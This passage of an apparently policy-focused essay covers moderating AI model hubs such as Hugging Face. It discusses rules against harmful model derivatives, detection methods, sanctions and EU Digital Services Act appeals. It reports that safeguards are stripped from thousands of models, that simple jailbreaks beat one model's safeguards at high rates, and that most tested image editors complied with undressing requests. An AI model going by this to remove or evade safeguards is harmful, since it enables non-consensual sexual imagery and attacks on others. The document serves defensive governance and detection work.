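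ConductAtlas records another clause that lets Hugging Face moderate content outside its listed categories as machine learning develops. The company could use it to justify almost any removal, but uploaders cannot tell from it in advance what they must avoid.

### When missing refusals should count

Stokel-Walker reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told him that such models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the modified models to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, worries that capabilities close to those of the best closed models are now available to anyone "regardless of intent".

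The developer of a tool that strips safeguards replied that it "turns a model into an answering machine". He calls the safeguards censorship. A novelist may want convincing dialogue for a villain, and a researcher may need to know how a model behaves without its refusals. Boudier (2026) points out in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that security teams also need models that will handle real attack data, although the one that helped Hugging Face in July still had its safeguards. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, said he felt "a bit torn" about the question.

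How much the removal matters depends partly on how strong the safeguards were. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Anthropic's own safeguarded models resisted the same techniques. According to Stokel-Walker, the Anthropic researchers also found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in another set of tests after its safeguards were removed. Stripping GLM-5.3 therefore saves an attacker some effort but gives them little they couldn't get from the original.

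The tool developer is right that missing refusals do not prove a harmful purpose, and Woodward is right that mass distribution helps people who could not have done the work themselves. A hub can act on both points by allowing these models under conditions, such as a clear label, and removing them only when there is other evidence against them.

### Where seven hubs agree

A hub writing a rule can compare it with what other hubs already restrict. Wang and colleagues had two experts independently code the policies of seven hubs that host image models. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The table regroups the study's 17 subjects by the hubs that restrict them.

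| Subject | Hubs that restrict it | Hubs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Real people's likenesses and deepfakes; hate, harassment and extremism; intellectual property infringement | All seven | None |
| Intimidating criminal conduct | Six | ModelScope |
| Minors in sexual contexts | Five | Shakker, TensorArt |
| Illegal drugs and regulated goods | Five | Civitai, ModelScope |
| Political misinformation | Five | Civitai, Hugging Face |
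| Coercive or illegal sexual acts; explicit sexual detail | Four | Hugging Face, Shakker, TensorArt |
| Death and injury; cruel violence | Four | ModelScope, Shakker, TensorArt |
| Spam and deception | Four | Civitai, Hugging Face, ModelScope |
| Sexualised posing; realistic sexual content | LiblibAI, ModelScope, SeaArt | Civitai, Hugging Face, Shakker, TensorArt |
| Self-harm and dangerous behaviour | Civitai, LiblibAI, SeaArt | Hugging Face, ModelScope, Shakker, TensorArt |
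| Horror and terror | LiblibAI | The other six |
| Health and medical information | SeaArt | The other six |

LiblibAI and SeaArt each restrict 16 of the 17 subjects, while Shakker and TensorArt restrict seven. The hubs differ most on sex involving adults. Sexualised posing was the most common subject in the study, with 17,499 models, but only three hubs restrict it.

A hub with a blank in this comparison may still forbid the content in question. For example, it may have no specific rule on sexual images of minors but forbid them under a general ban on illegal material. The coding is also debatable in places. It shows no rule on spam and deception at Hugging Face, although the hub's policy has "Spam" in a heading, perhaps because the experts took that part to be about users' behaviour and not about what models produce. The study does not cover hacking because it concerned image models.

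The agreement about real people is the most useful result for someone drafting a rule. A hub that bans sexual deepfakes of real people follows a norm that its competitors in several countries already accept, so it need not worry much about seeming unusual, but it would have to make its own case for banning horror.

### Why licence terms weaken down the chain

A hub can't always avoid these choices by enforcing the original developer's licence, because the page for a repackaged copy of Larch may not mention it. In that case, the person who downloads the copy has not accepted the licence's restrictions, and the hub would have to trace the model's ancestry to find them.

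Developers often make this worse. Chae and colleagues point out that Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 popular models in their sample, but does not refer to it in the models' documentation or licences. Some DeepSeek models carry a permissive licence alongside the terms of the other models they were built on. It is also unsettled which later models a licence covers, for example whether it covers a new model trained on an old one's outputs. A developer who wants to forbid particular uses cannot choose a standard open-source licence, because the definition of open source rules out such restrictions.

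Some developers use licences that set conditions on how a model is used. Hugging Face promoted one family of these, OpenRAIL. Gorwa and Veale cite figures showing that OpenRAIL's share of Hugging Face's model repositories grew from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. An OpenRAIL licence ends if the user tries to predict who will commit crimes, for instance, or makes realistic pictures of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. A hub enforcing it has to decide what counts as realistic, and then has to interpret different wording when it enforces another licence.

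The GLM-5.3 licence does not help, because an uploader can advertise a derivative for hacking without breaching it. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word. Its one added condition requires companies with revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before they sell access to the model.

Enforcing every licence can also require a hub to enforce rules it would never have written. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing, citing an underlying voice program's licence, which prohibited "religious and political activities". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of President Biden were still available. A co-founder had also cited Hugging Face's own ban on impersonation without consent, which would apply equally to Biden. Gorwa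 and Veale could not determine whether a government, the program's developer or someone else had complained about the Xi model. GitHub had received a request from China about similar software in 2021 and apparently declined to remove it worldwide.

### A model clause, with notes

The clause below is for a general model hub. It covers what the hub may restrict and leaves the procedure to other parts of the terms.

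> **1.** You may not share a model, adapter or other model file that someone has designed, modified or promoted for:
> (a) making sexual images, video or audio of a real person without that person's explicit consent;
> (b) making sexual material involving minors; or
> (c) entering, damaging or disrupting computer systems without their owners' permission.

The wording adapts GitHub's but leaves out "suggest in any way", because that phrase could penalise a developer for warning about misuse. "Modified" covers a harmful derivative of a harmless model. The reference to permission in (c) protects security testers, but a page offering ransomware for use on strangers would clearly break the rule. A hub can add other purposes, but each should name a harm that a reviewer can recognise.

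> **2.** To decide what a file is for, we consider its name, description, sample outputs, training data and settings, the pages it links to, the files stored with it and the help its uploader gives. We may also test it. A disclaimer does not outweigh other evidence.

This paragraph addresses uploaders who comply in form only. The list includes the files stored with a model because of cases like the celebrity video model. Capability and training data count here as evidence of purpose, so Larch would stay up even though people can misuse it with an adapter.

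> **3.** Removing a model's safeguards does not by itself break this rule. If you share such a model, say on its page that the safeguards are gone and name the original model. We may require you to gate the files, and we may decline to run the model for visitors.

An uploader who hides the change violates this paragraph of the rule, so the hub can act without proving what the model is for. Honest uploaders do a little more work. The gate will not stop a determined attacker, particularly if the hub doesn't verify names. Gorwa and Veale suggest that unverified contact forms may amount to "friction theatre".

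> **4.** We may restrict a file that satisfies paragraphs 1 to 3 if reliable evidence shows that people use it mainly for a purpose listed in paragraph 1.

The word "mainly" keeps the rule from covering a general image editor that a minority of users abuse. A hub will rarely know the exact share of use that is abusive, but it may have complaints from victims, links from sites that sell fake nudes and no sign of any other use.

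> **5.** We may restrict any model, including a developer's original release, if a sound evaluation shows that it would give an amateur substantial new help in killing large numbers of people.

Here capability alone is enough, because waiting for proof of purpose or use could be disastrous. Hugging Face already has a similar rule for two other harms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that their content "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The word "new" requires a comparison with what people can already get, including the model a derivative came from. Original releases are included because it would make little sense to remove a hobbyist's copy and keep an equally dangerous original.

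> **6.** We will remove a file for breaching another party's licence only if the licensor asks us to and shows that the licence applies. We do not enforce licence terms that restrict political expression.

Larch's developer can still use this paragraph if she can trace a copy back to her model. If the copy is for undressing people, the hub can rely on paragraph 1 without waiting for her.

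## Finding the models that break the rule

A hub that adopts a rule like this one still has to find the files the rule covers. Staff can't read nearly three million model pages, so they need easier ways to decide which ones to look at. The easiest is to wait for complaints, followed by searching the pages for words that suggest the rule applies, having a language model read the pages, inspecting the code of demos, running tests, and comparing one model's weights with another's.

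### Complaints from users

A hub spends nothing on a complaint until it arrives, and the complaint may contain facts that no scan could supply. An actress, for example, knows whether she consented to an adapter that depicts her. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, according to Wang and colleagues. Transformer asked the company about models for making celebrity pornography and sent it the address of every page its reporters had reviewed. The company's head of communications said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged anyone who knew of such content to report it.

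Complaints miss files that outsiders never notice. Wang and colleagues traced 942 Hugging Face repositories that stored files for an outside archive of image models. 62% of the repositories had no description, and another 18% had an empty one. Two held the same 9,982 files, including 365 models the researchers had identified as advertised for restricted uses. A visitor to such a page sees a long list of file names, and a woman whose face one of the models reproduces would probably never find it. Measuring how much complaints miss is hard because it requires counting files that nobody reported.

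A complaint also tends to cover only one page, so a reviewer should check the uploader's other files too. Doing so might have prevented the inconsistent result in the GLM-5.3 case.

### Searching for words

Searching names, tags and descriptions also takes little effort, and it works well when uploaders want customers to find their models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used this kind of information to identify almost 35,000 deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai.

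A keyword search also picks up many pages that break no rule. A page that says "This model will not undress people" contains the same keyword as one advertising undressing. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face for models with their safeguards removed, which used 55 terms in several languages and all the uploads of 15 prolific uploaders. The search produced 17,727 candidates, and a language model then rejected about 30% of them.

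Some uploaders disguise sensitive terms in model names by altering the spelling. Wang and colleagues found only 66 such models among almost 24,000, but they had collected the models by keyword search, which would have missed any model that hid every telling word.

Four developers in the same study used keyword filters for their own purposes by pasting 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases, unrelated to the models, into the descriptions of 12 models. They wanted to trace unauthorised copies, and a copy that kept the phrases might also trigger a stricter platform's filters. A hub that automatically deleted such a copy would unknowingly enforce an outside developer's claim to the model.

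### Having a language model read the page

A language model can usually tell an offer to undress people from a promise not to, and some can also examine the sample pictures. Engineers measure the accuracy of such a classifier by its recall, the share of true cases it finds, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The classifier used by Wang and colleagues had a recall of about 94% and a precision of about 88%, judged against two human experts. The experts agreed on about 94% of their labels, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were probably hard cases.

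These figures come from 500 image models that a keyword search had already selected. They are little help in estimating how often the classifier would wrongly flag a weather-forecasting model or a speech recogniser, and a hub scanning its whole catalogue would mostly encounter models like those.

The classifier also depends on what the uploader publishes. If the repackager of Larch's derivative calls it a "portrait tool" and shows only holiday photographs, the model will probably pass. The archive repositories without descriptions give a classifier almost no text to analyze. A hub could require a description before it makes a file public. Some uploaders would lie, but a false description is useful evidence when a reviewer later tests the model.

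### What a demo's code reveals

Demos give a hub more to inspect, because the code that runs the model is on the hub's own machines. The AI Forensics audit of July 2026 began with demos. On 25 June, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to look for safety checks in the code of every Space that produced images or video. According to Senator Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee, nearly 500 were reviewed.

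None of the demos checked what users submitted, and only about 15 of them (3%) checked their own output. Most of those used a checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image models. It returns an error when it detects a sexually explicit picture. People who upload full models seem no more inclined to use it. Of the 1,141 full models that Wang and colleagues collected, 45 included the checker, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

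Reading code can reveal a missing filter before anyone has used the demo, but it can't show whether the model itself would refuse a request, and it may overlook a filter on an outside service that the demo calls. Bouchaud and Semenzin left out private and gated Spaces, and they published no error rate for GLM-5.2's readings. Errors in those readings would probably not change the conclusion much, since even if GLM-5.2 had overlooked ten filters, the true share would be about 5% instead of 3%. The sample is a bigger limitation, because the most-liked demos may differ from the rest of the 1.5 million.

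A missing filter doesn't prove that a demo breaks a rule about purpose either, because some demos, such as one that sharpens photographs of birds, have little need for a filter.

### Testing what a model does

The missing filters would matter less if the models behind the demos refused to undress people, so the researchers tested the models too. Seven of the nine models that powered the top image-editing Spaces under Hugging Face's default ranking complied with one plain request for a topless picture. The researchers used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming a real person.

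A test like this catches a model that breaks the rule even if its page doesn't mention nudity. It can also miss one, because the two models that did not comply might have complied with differently worded prompts. The researchers deliberately did not try to trick the models. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole hub, but they were the ones a visitor was most likely to come across.

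Showing that a model can do something harmful is also much easier than showing that someone made it for that purpose. Wang and colleagues gave 34 harmful requests to 170 derivatives advertised for restricted uses and to 18 of the general models they came from. Another AI model scored the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07. The derivatives averaged 3.42 on requests that matched their advertised purpose, or 3.49 when the researchers added the words that uploaders recommend for activating them. A hub that removed every model scoring above 3 would therefore remove many general models too. Advertised purpose separates the two groups better than this test does and takes far less work to check.

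A more specific test should do better. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026) describes a system that sends a demo a picture of a clothed person. One program then checks whether the output still shows that person's face, and another looks for sexual content. The system flags the demo only if it finds both, so a demo that draws nude pictures of imaginary people would pass. Bouchaud and Faddoul ran the system on Hugging Face and found multiple image-editing Spaces that could undress the person in a picture.

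They give no error rate, but they acknowledge the test's weaknesses. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as the same person. A nudity detector will miss sexualised pictures of clothed people, which some users had requested. The test also misses models that produce a celebrity's face from a name alone, because there is no original picture to compare against.

Hubs cannot freely test whether a model will generate sexual images of children, because making such an image, even as a test, may be a crime. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes checking the model itself for signs that someone fine-tuned it on such images, without generating any. The proposed method combines several kinds of analysis, including inspection of the model's parameters. It is still only a proposal, and the paper recommends controlled experiments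 to find out whether it works.

### A week of real requests

The last part of the audit examined what people asked Hugging Face demos to do. No collection of real requests existed, so the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces and logged what visitors asked for. The demos never produced a picture and showed every visitor a generic error message instead. The researchers recorded no accounts, internet addresses or device details, and they told visitors in a notice not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use.

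In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. To limit their own exposure to the material, they sorted the requests with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google that can read text and pictures, then checked a subset by hand. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of requests.

| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
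| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise, 95% were women. The most surprising result is that nearly all of these requests involved people the researchers could not recognise, since deepfake scandals tend to come to light when they affect celebrities. Some of these people may have been AI-generated, but the researchers could not tell how many. A hub that protected only famous people would miss most of the potential victims.

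Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs for sexual use. That is reasonable for a comparison with demos that do advertise it, but the figure could be too high for ordinary image editors. The researchers removed duplicate requests but could not count people, so a visitor who got repeated errors and reworded the same request twenty times would count twenty times, while someone who wanted to remove a background might have given up after one error. The figure describes requests to a few new demos over seven days, not the share of Hugging Face's users who want to undress women.

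Using Gemma 4 adds more uncertainty, because the researchers give no error rate for it and judging whether a person in a photograph is under 18 is hard for both people and machines. In a later note, they write that children were the targets in up to 4.5% of cases, but 6.7% of the sexual requests is 4.9% of all requests. The difference is about four requests, which is too small to change the finding. Even if one in ten of the requests Gemma 4 labelled sexual were not, almost two-thirds of all requests would still have been sexual.

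### Comparing weights

All the methods so far look at a model's page or its behaviour. Comparing the weights can show that two models are related even when an uploader has changed the name and deleted the description. A hub could use this method to connect the repackaged copy of Larch's derivative to the original.

The simplest comparison uses a hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a hub can instantly recognise a file it has removed before. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, and compressing a model changes nearly all of its numbers, so hashes do not catch repackaged copies.

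For those, the hub has to compare the numbers themselves. One common measure is cosine similarity. If W is a table of weights in one model and V is the matching table in another, then

similarity = (W · V) / (‖W‖ × ‖V‖)

The top line multiplies each number in W by the number in the same position in V and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the sizes of the two tables, where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Identical tables score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

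An ordinary derivative is easy to recognise because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. If fine-tuning changes W by 1% of its size, in an unrelated direction, the similarity between the old table and the new one is about 0.99995. If compression introduces an error of 10%, the similarity is still about 0.995. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, would typically score within 0.001 of zero.

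Adapters need a slightly different comparison because they do not contain the base model's weights. The hub should multiply each adapter's two thin tables, B and A, and compare the products, since two adapters can have different tables and still make the same change to the model.

The method can fail in several ways. Someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison. A merged model may resemble several parents. A model trained on another's outputs may behave much like it but share none of its weights. The hub also needs the model's files, so it can't compare a model that a demo calls on somebody else's server. In that case, a fingerprint might help. A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then put the question to a suspicious service. But later fine-tuning may erase the answer, and the service may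 filter it out.

The error rate depends on how similar two models must be before a hub calls them related. The hub can measure this rate on models whose base model it already knows. It has plenty of these, since 92% of the models in Wang and colleagues' collection had a disclosed base model.

Ancestry alone is poor evidence of harm. Larch has many harmless descendants, so a close match to Larch doesn't show whether a model undresses people. A close match to a derivative that a reviewer has already found to break the rule is far stronger evidence. Weight comparison is therefore most useful after another method has found the first bad file.

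### Whether Hugging Face could filter its platform

After the audit, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. According to Hassan's letter, the company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible.

The company is right about stored files. There is no request or picture to check until someone runs the model, and people who download a file run it elsewhere. Hugging Face can still enforce the rule by reading the model's page, recognising files it has removed before and testing suspicious models itself.

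The claim is weaker for Spaces, which run on Hugging Face's machines. Defenders of the claim argue that no single filter would fit every Space, because each is a program written by a user. This argument has some merit. One demo might accept a photograph and a sentence, another a sketch, and a third might send its input to an outside company and display the result. A filter would also have to understand requests in at least the 33 languages that appeared in one week.

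Bouchaud and Faddoul reply that the programs are less varied than they seem. Of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces, 83% use Gradio, a toolkit for building AI demos. Other software can operate almost any demo built with Gradio, and their detection system depends on this. In an update to the audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin conclude that automatic detection is technically feasible and that using it would substantially reduce the risks they had documented.

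Hugging Face was describing a filter that examines every request as it arrives, while the researchers built a test that can be run on a demo from time to time. The test doesn't disprove the company's claim, but it makes the claim a poor reason for inaction. A hub that cannot check every image can still test its popular image editors each week, and again whenever their code changes, and turn off the ones that fail. This would miss some demos, including those built with other tools and any that behave better when they detect a test. The 83% figure comes from popular demos, and the rate may be lower among obscure ones.

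Live filtering also looks feasible for part of the platform. Wang and colleagues suggest that hubs build safety checks into the systems that run models for visitors, where uploaders can't switch them off. Hugging Face could start with demos that use its own hosted-inference service, since it already receives those requests in a standard form.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. The illustrative calculation below assumes a hub with 2.9 million repositories, of which 12,360, or about 0.43%, break its rule. The 12,360 figure is 10a Labs' count of Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards. The rule proposed earlier would allow many of these repositories, so the figure serves here only as a realistic size for the problem.

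Suppose the classifier has a recall of 94%, as in the image-model study, and wrongly flags 1% of the repositories that follow the rule. The 1% is an assumption, and probably a generous one. The classifier would correctly flag

0.94 × 12,360 ≈ 11,600

and wrongly flag

0.01 × (2,900,000 − 12,360) ≈ 28,900

Only about 29% of its flags would be right, and it would miss about 740 repositories that break the rule. Precision in the image-model study was much higher, at 88%, mainly because a keyword search had already removed most of the harmless models.

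If the hub deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would delete more than two repositories that follow the rule for every one that breaks it. So people have to check the flags, and how much work that takes depends mostly on the false-positive rate. The table assumes ten minutes of review per flag.

| Rule-abiding repositories wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Review time |
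|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,600 | 2,900 | 80% | 2,400 hours |
| 1% | 11,600 | 28,900 | 29% | 6,700 hours |
| 5% | 11,600 | 144,400 | 7% | 26,000 hours |

In the middle case, four full-time reviewers could finish the review in about a year. At $40 an hour, it would cost the hub about $270,000, or $23 for every repository correctly found. Ten minutes may well be enough to read a page, but running a model to see what it does could take an hour, which would raise the cost to about $1.6 million, or roughly $140 for each correct finding. A large company could afford either sum, but a small hub run by volunteers would struggle to.

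Most of the work is in checking the backlog. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day. Under the same assumptions, the classifier would flag about 35 of them, ten correctly, and one reviewer could check all 35 in six hours. A hub that starts scanning while it is small avoids most of the work.

A large hub can reduce the backlog by combining methods. It could start with keyword matches, as 10a Labs did. Checking all 17,727 matches by hand would take about 3,000 hours, less than half the time in the middle case, but would miss models with blank or bland descriptions. The hub could also start with the most popular repositories. The 621 image models that Wang and colleagues flagged on Hugging Face averaged about 700 downloads each, while most models on the hub have fewer than 200, though a few very popular flagged models may account for much of that average. The hub should check demos before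 files of similar popularity, because visitors can use a demo immediately.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially after hours of looking at harmless pages. If they confirmed 5% of the false flags in the middle case, the hub would still act against about 1,400 repositories that had broken no rule.

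## Choosing a sanction, giving reasons and hearing appeals

The hub should allow for its own mistakes when it chooses a sanction. If reviewers wrongly confirm flags against 1,400 repositories, hiding them from search does little lasting damage compared with deleting them. The hub also needs to tell uploaders what happened and give them a way to get a wrong decision reversed.

### Six sanctions, from mildest to harshest

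The responses in Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, include asking the uploader for changes, "unranking" the content, tagging it "Not for All Audiences", disabling access and closing the account. The table covers six sanctions available to a hub that also runs demos.

| Sanction | What it prevents | Who bears the burden | Undoing a mistake |
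|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Use by people who did not realise what the model does | The uploader, slightly | Delete the label |
| Removal from search | Chance discovery; anyone with the link can still download | The uploader, who loses new users | Relist the model; missed visitors may not return |
| Gating | Anonymous and casual downloads | Everyone who wants the file, including people whose software fetches it automatically | Lift the gate; the hub or author still holds users' details |
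| Switching off the hosted demo | Use in a browser by people without suitable hardware | Visitors and the uploader | Restart the demo |
| Removing the file | New downloads from that page | The uploader and anyone whose software depends on the page | Restore the file, if the hub kept a copy |
| Suspending the account | New uploads from that account | The uploader's harmless projects and any colleagues who use them | Reopen the account; colleagues may have moved their work by then |

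The order of severity is only approximate. Someone with only a phone would rather have the files gated than lose the demo, but a researcher who wants the files would rather lose the demo. The hub should choose the mildest sanction that interrupts the harm. A warning label on Larch's undressing derivative would achieve nothing, because its users want it for undressing people.

Gorwa and Veale explain that gating a model on Hugging Face can also send each user's contact details to the repository's owner. If the hub made a suspected criminal gate his model, he could receive the names of investigators who downloaded it. A hub that imposes a gate should therefore collect the details itself.

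Suspension needs the strongest justification because it also affects work that nobody has complained about. But Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, requires platforms above a certain size to warn and then temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must consider the number of illegal items, their share of the user's uploads, their seriousness and, if possible, the user's intent. Three illegal adapters out of four uploads are much stronger grounds for suspension than three out of 3,000.

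### What a fair process requires

Due process developed mainly as a protection against governments. A private hub can usually remove a model without a court hearing, but it can still adopt the same basic protections. In May 2018 a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard for internet platforms. Under it, platforms should provide figures on moderation, notify affected users and offer a robust appeals process. According to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, the figures should cover both removed posts and suspended accounts, and each affected user should be told the reason.

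A model hub should publish its rules in advance and tell the uploader when it enforces them. It should give reasons specific enough to dispute and let the uploader respond. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear any appeal. If the uploader wins, the hub should restore the files along with the page, discussions and links. Every stage needs a deadline, because a company whose product depends on the model can't wait a year for a reply.

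The DSA makes much of this compulsory. Article 14 requires the terms to describe the restrictions, the use of automated tools and the complaints procedure. Under Article 17, a host that restricts something as illegal or against its terms must send the affected user a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. The statement must give:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the countries it covers;
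- the facts, including whether the case began with a complaint and whether the host used automated tools;
- the law or term the host relied on, and why the item breaks it;
- the ways to contest the decision.

The host doesn't have to give reasons when it acts against deceptive, high-volume commercial content, when it doesn't have the user's electronic contact details, or when it is following certain orders from authorities. It should name the person who complained only if this is strictly necessary. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) gives the example of a trademark dispute, in which the uploader needs to know who claims the right. Someone accused of sharing child abuse images usually doesn't need to know who reported them.

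Article 17 clearly covers removal, demotion in search and account suspension. It probably also covers gating and switching off a demo, since both restrict access. Husovec thinks a label alone usually falls outside it, unless the host also hides or blurs the content. A cautious hub would give reasons for all six sanctions, because explaining a label takes only a sentence.

Article 20 gives users, including people whose reports the platform rejected, at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so a platform cannot leave it entirely to software. The answer must be "timely", but Article 20 sets no fixed deadline and does not require a different reviewer. Mozilla accepts appeals both from users and from people whose reports it rejected, and sends them to a dedicated queue.

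A dissatisfied user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body of their choice under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. The user pays little or nothing to bring the dispute, and if the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A hub therefore has a financial reason to correct obvious mistakes itself, even though the body's decision does not bind either side.

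### Which duties apply to which hosts

The duties depend on a company's size and on whether it shows users' material to the public. The DSA's small-firm exemption covers companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A model hub is an online platform because it distributes files publicly, while a cloud company that stores customers' files is usually only a host.

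| Provider | Statement of reasons | Internal appeal | Outside dispute body | Yearly moderation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hub | Yes | No | No | No |
| Medium or large hub | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small cloud host | Yes | No | No | No |
| Medium or large cloud host | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Larger company that only carries or caches traffic | No | No | No | Yes |

A hobbyist who runs a model hub must therefore explain each removal, while a giant cloud company need not offer customers an internal appeal. Husovec defends the general approach of placing the heaviest duties on public-facing services, where most disputes arise. But a cloud company may cut off a customer's whole business, so it has good reason to offer an appeal voluntarily. In either case, the customer may still be able to sue under national law.

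Medium and large platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale found no comparable figure from Hugging Face at the time.

### What three hubs tell their users

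Hugging Face's 2022 Terms of Service let it suspend anyone's access "with or without cause" and "with or without notice". But in its content policy, dated April 2025, the company lets users contest a decision by email and promises a diligent review. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no notice period or deadline for resolving the complaint. Hugging Face also commits to taking part in outside dispute settlement in good faith, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. The DSA entitles affected users to a statement of reasons regardless of Hugging Face's terms.

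The terms could also undermine a successful appeal. Hugging Face says it will try to delete a user's content within 90 days of the account being cancelled, and this seems to include accounts that the company closes itself. A user who appealed in the fifth month, as Article 20 allows, might win after the content had already been deleted. The hub should keep the files until the deadline for appeals has passed.

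Hugging Face has a clearer procedure for copyright disputes than for accusations that an uploader made a hacking tool, which have no comparable timetable. In a copyright dispute, it checks the complaint, informs the uploader and disables the file, and the uploader can then send a counter-notice. If the counter-notice is valid, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas.

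Finding the right address for an appeal can also be difficult. In *Need Help*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a locked-out user had already written to one company address, and another participant suggested two more. The thread covers only one user's experience, but the person who suggested the addresses also mentioned public examples of the company restoring locked accounts.

A more serious flaw in the reporting button is that using it on a repository opens a public discussion. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, only reports about comments go to the moderation team. A woman who found an adapter of herself would therefore draw more attention to the adapter by reporting it. In the letter for the Joint Economic Committee, Hassan asked how people in this position can notify the company, and how many Spaces and other tools it had removed or otherwise acted against. The letter set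 a deadline of 20 August 2026. No public reply is known.

Hugging Face keeps a public collection of takedown notices it has received. These show what other people asked for, but not how many models the company removed or how often it reversed a decision. The yearly report under Article 15 of the DSA should cover both, as well as the median time taken to decide complaints. Hugging Face (2023) sent the EU comments on these reports, but it is unclear whether the company has published one. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission said in July 2026 it was examining the AI Forensics findings about Hugging Face and pointed to the DSA.

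GitHub users can seek reinstatement by removing the offending content and agreeing to follow the rules, or by disputing the decision. The first option suits a model with a careless description, which its uploader can correct in minutes. GitHub also publishes a data set on reinstatements, including those after appeals, so outsiders can at least see how often it restores accounts and projects.

Civitai's appeals and removal counts are harder to establish. Its best-documented notice was for its ban on models of real people. According to 404 Media, Civitai promised uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. Users copied the models to Hugging Face during that time. The warning was fair to people with harmless fan art, but it also helped preserve models that others used to make fake pornography.

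### Acting before the uploader can answer

If a reviewer finds an adapter made to produce child sexual abuse images, the hub should block the file immediately, without first warning the uploader, because nothing the uploader could say would justify sharing it and each download creates another copy. Article 18 of the DSA also requires hosts to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Husovec lists child sexual abuse offences among these crimes and concludes that the host has to retain the suspected material. Keeping such a tool may be an offence in some countries, so the hub should isolate the file and take legal advice.

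The duty to give reasons is a problem here, because explaining the block promptly could alert a suspect, who might then destroy evidence. Husovec notes that orders from authorities can delay or limit the explanation. The hub should therefore contact the police as soon as it blocks the file and ask whether they want to issue such an order.

Most complaints are less clear. Let p be the probability that a complaint is right, h the daily harm that blocking would prevent if it is right, and c the daily cost of blocking if it is wrong. Blocking before hearing the uploader makes sense when

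p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (h + c)

Suppose blocking prevents nine times as much harm if the complaint is right as it causes if the complaint is wrong. A 10% chance that the complaint is right is then enough to justify blocking. If the two harms are equal, the chance must exceed 50%. Nobody can measure either harm exactly, but comparing them shows why a hub can act on weaker evidence against an undressing app than against a widely used security tool. Blocking has little value when the likely attackers already have the file, because it then prevents little harm.

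When the hub does block first, a short hold is usually better than deletion. Nobody can download the model during the hold, but the hub keeps the files and the page while the uploader responds. The hub should give the uploader its reasons on the first day. A week is enough for most disputes. If the hub has not decided by then, it should restore access automatically, because an indefinite hold would in effect delete the model without a decision. If there is a credible complaint about sexual images, however, the hold should continue until the hub decides, because the person depicted should not suffer for the hub's delay.

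### A security model, from complaint to appeal

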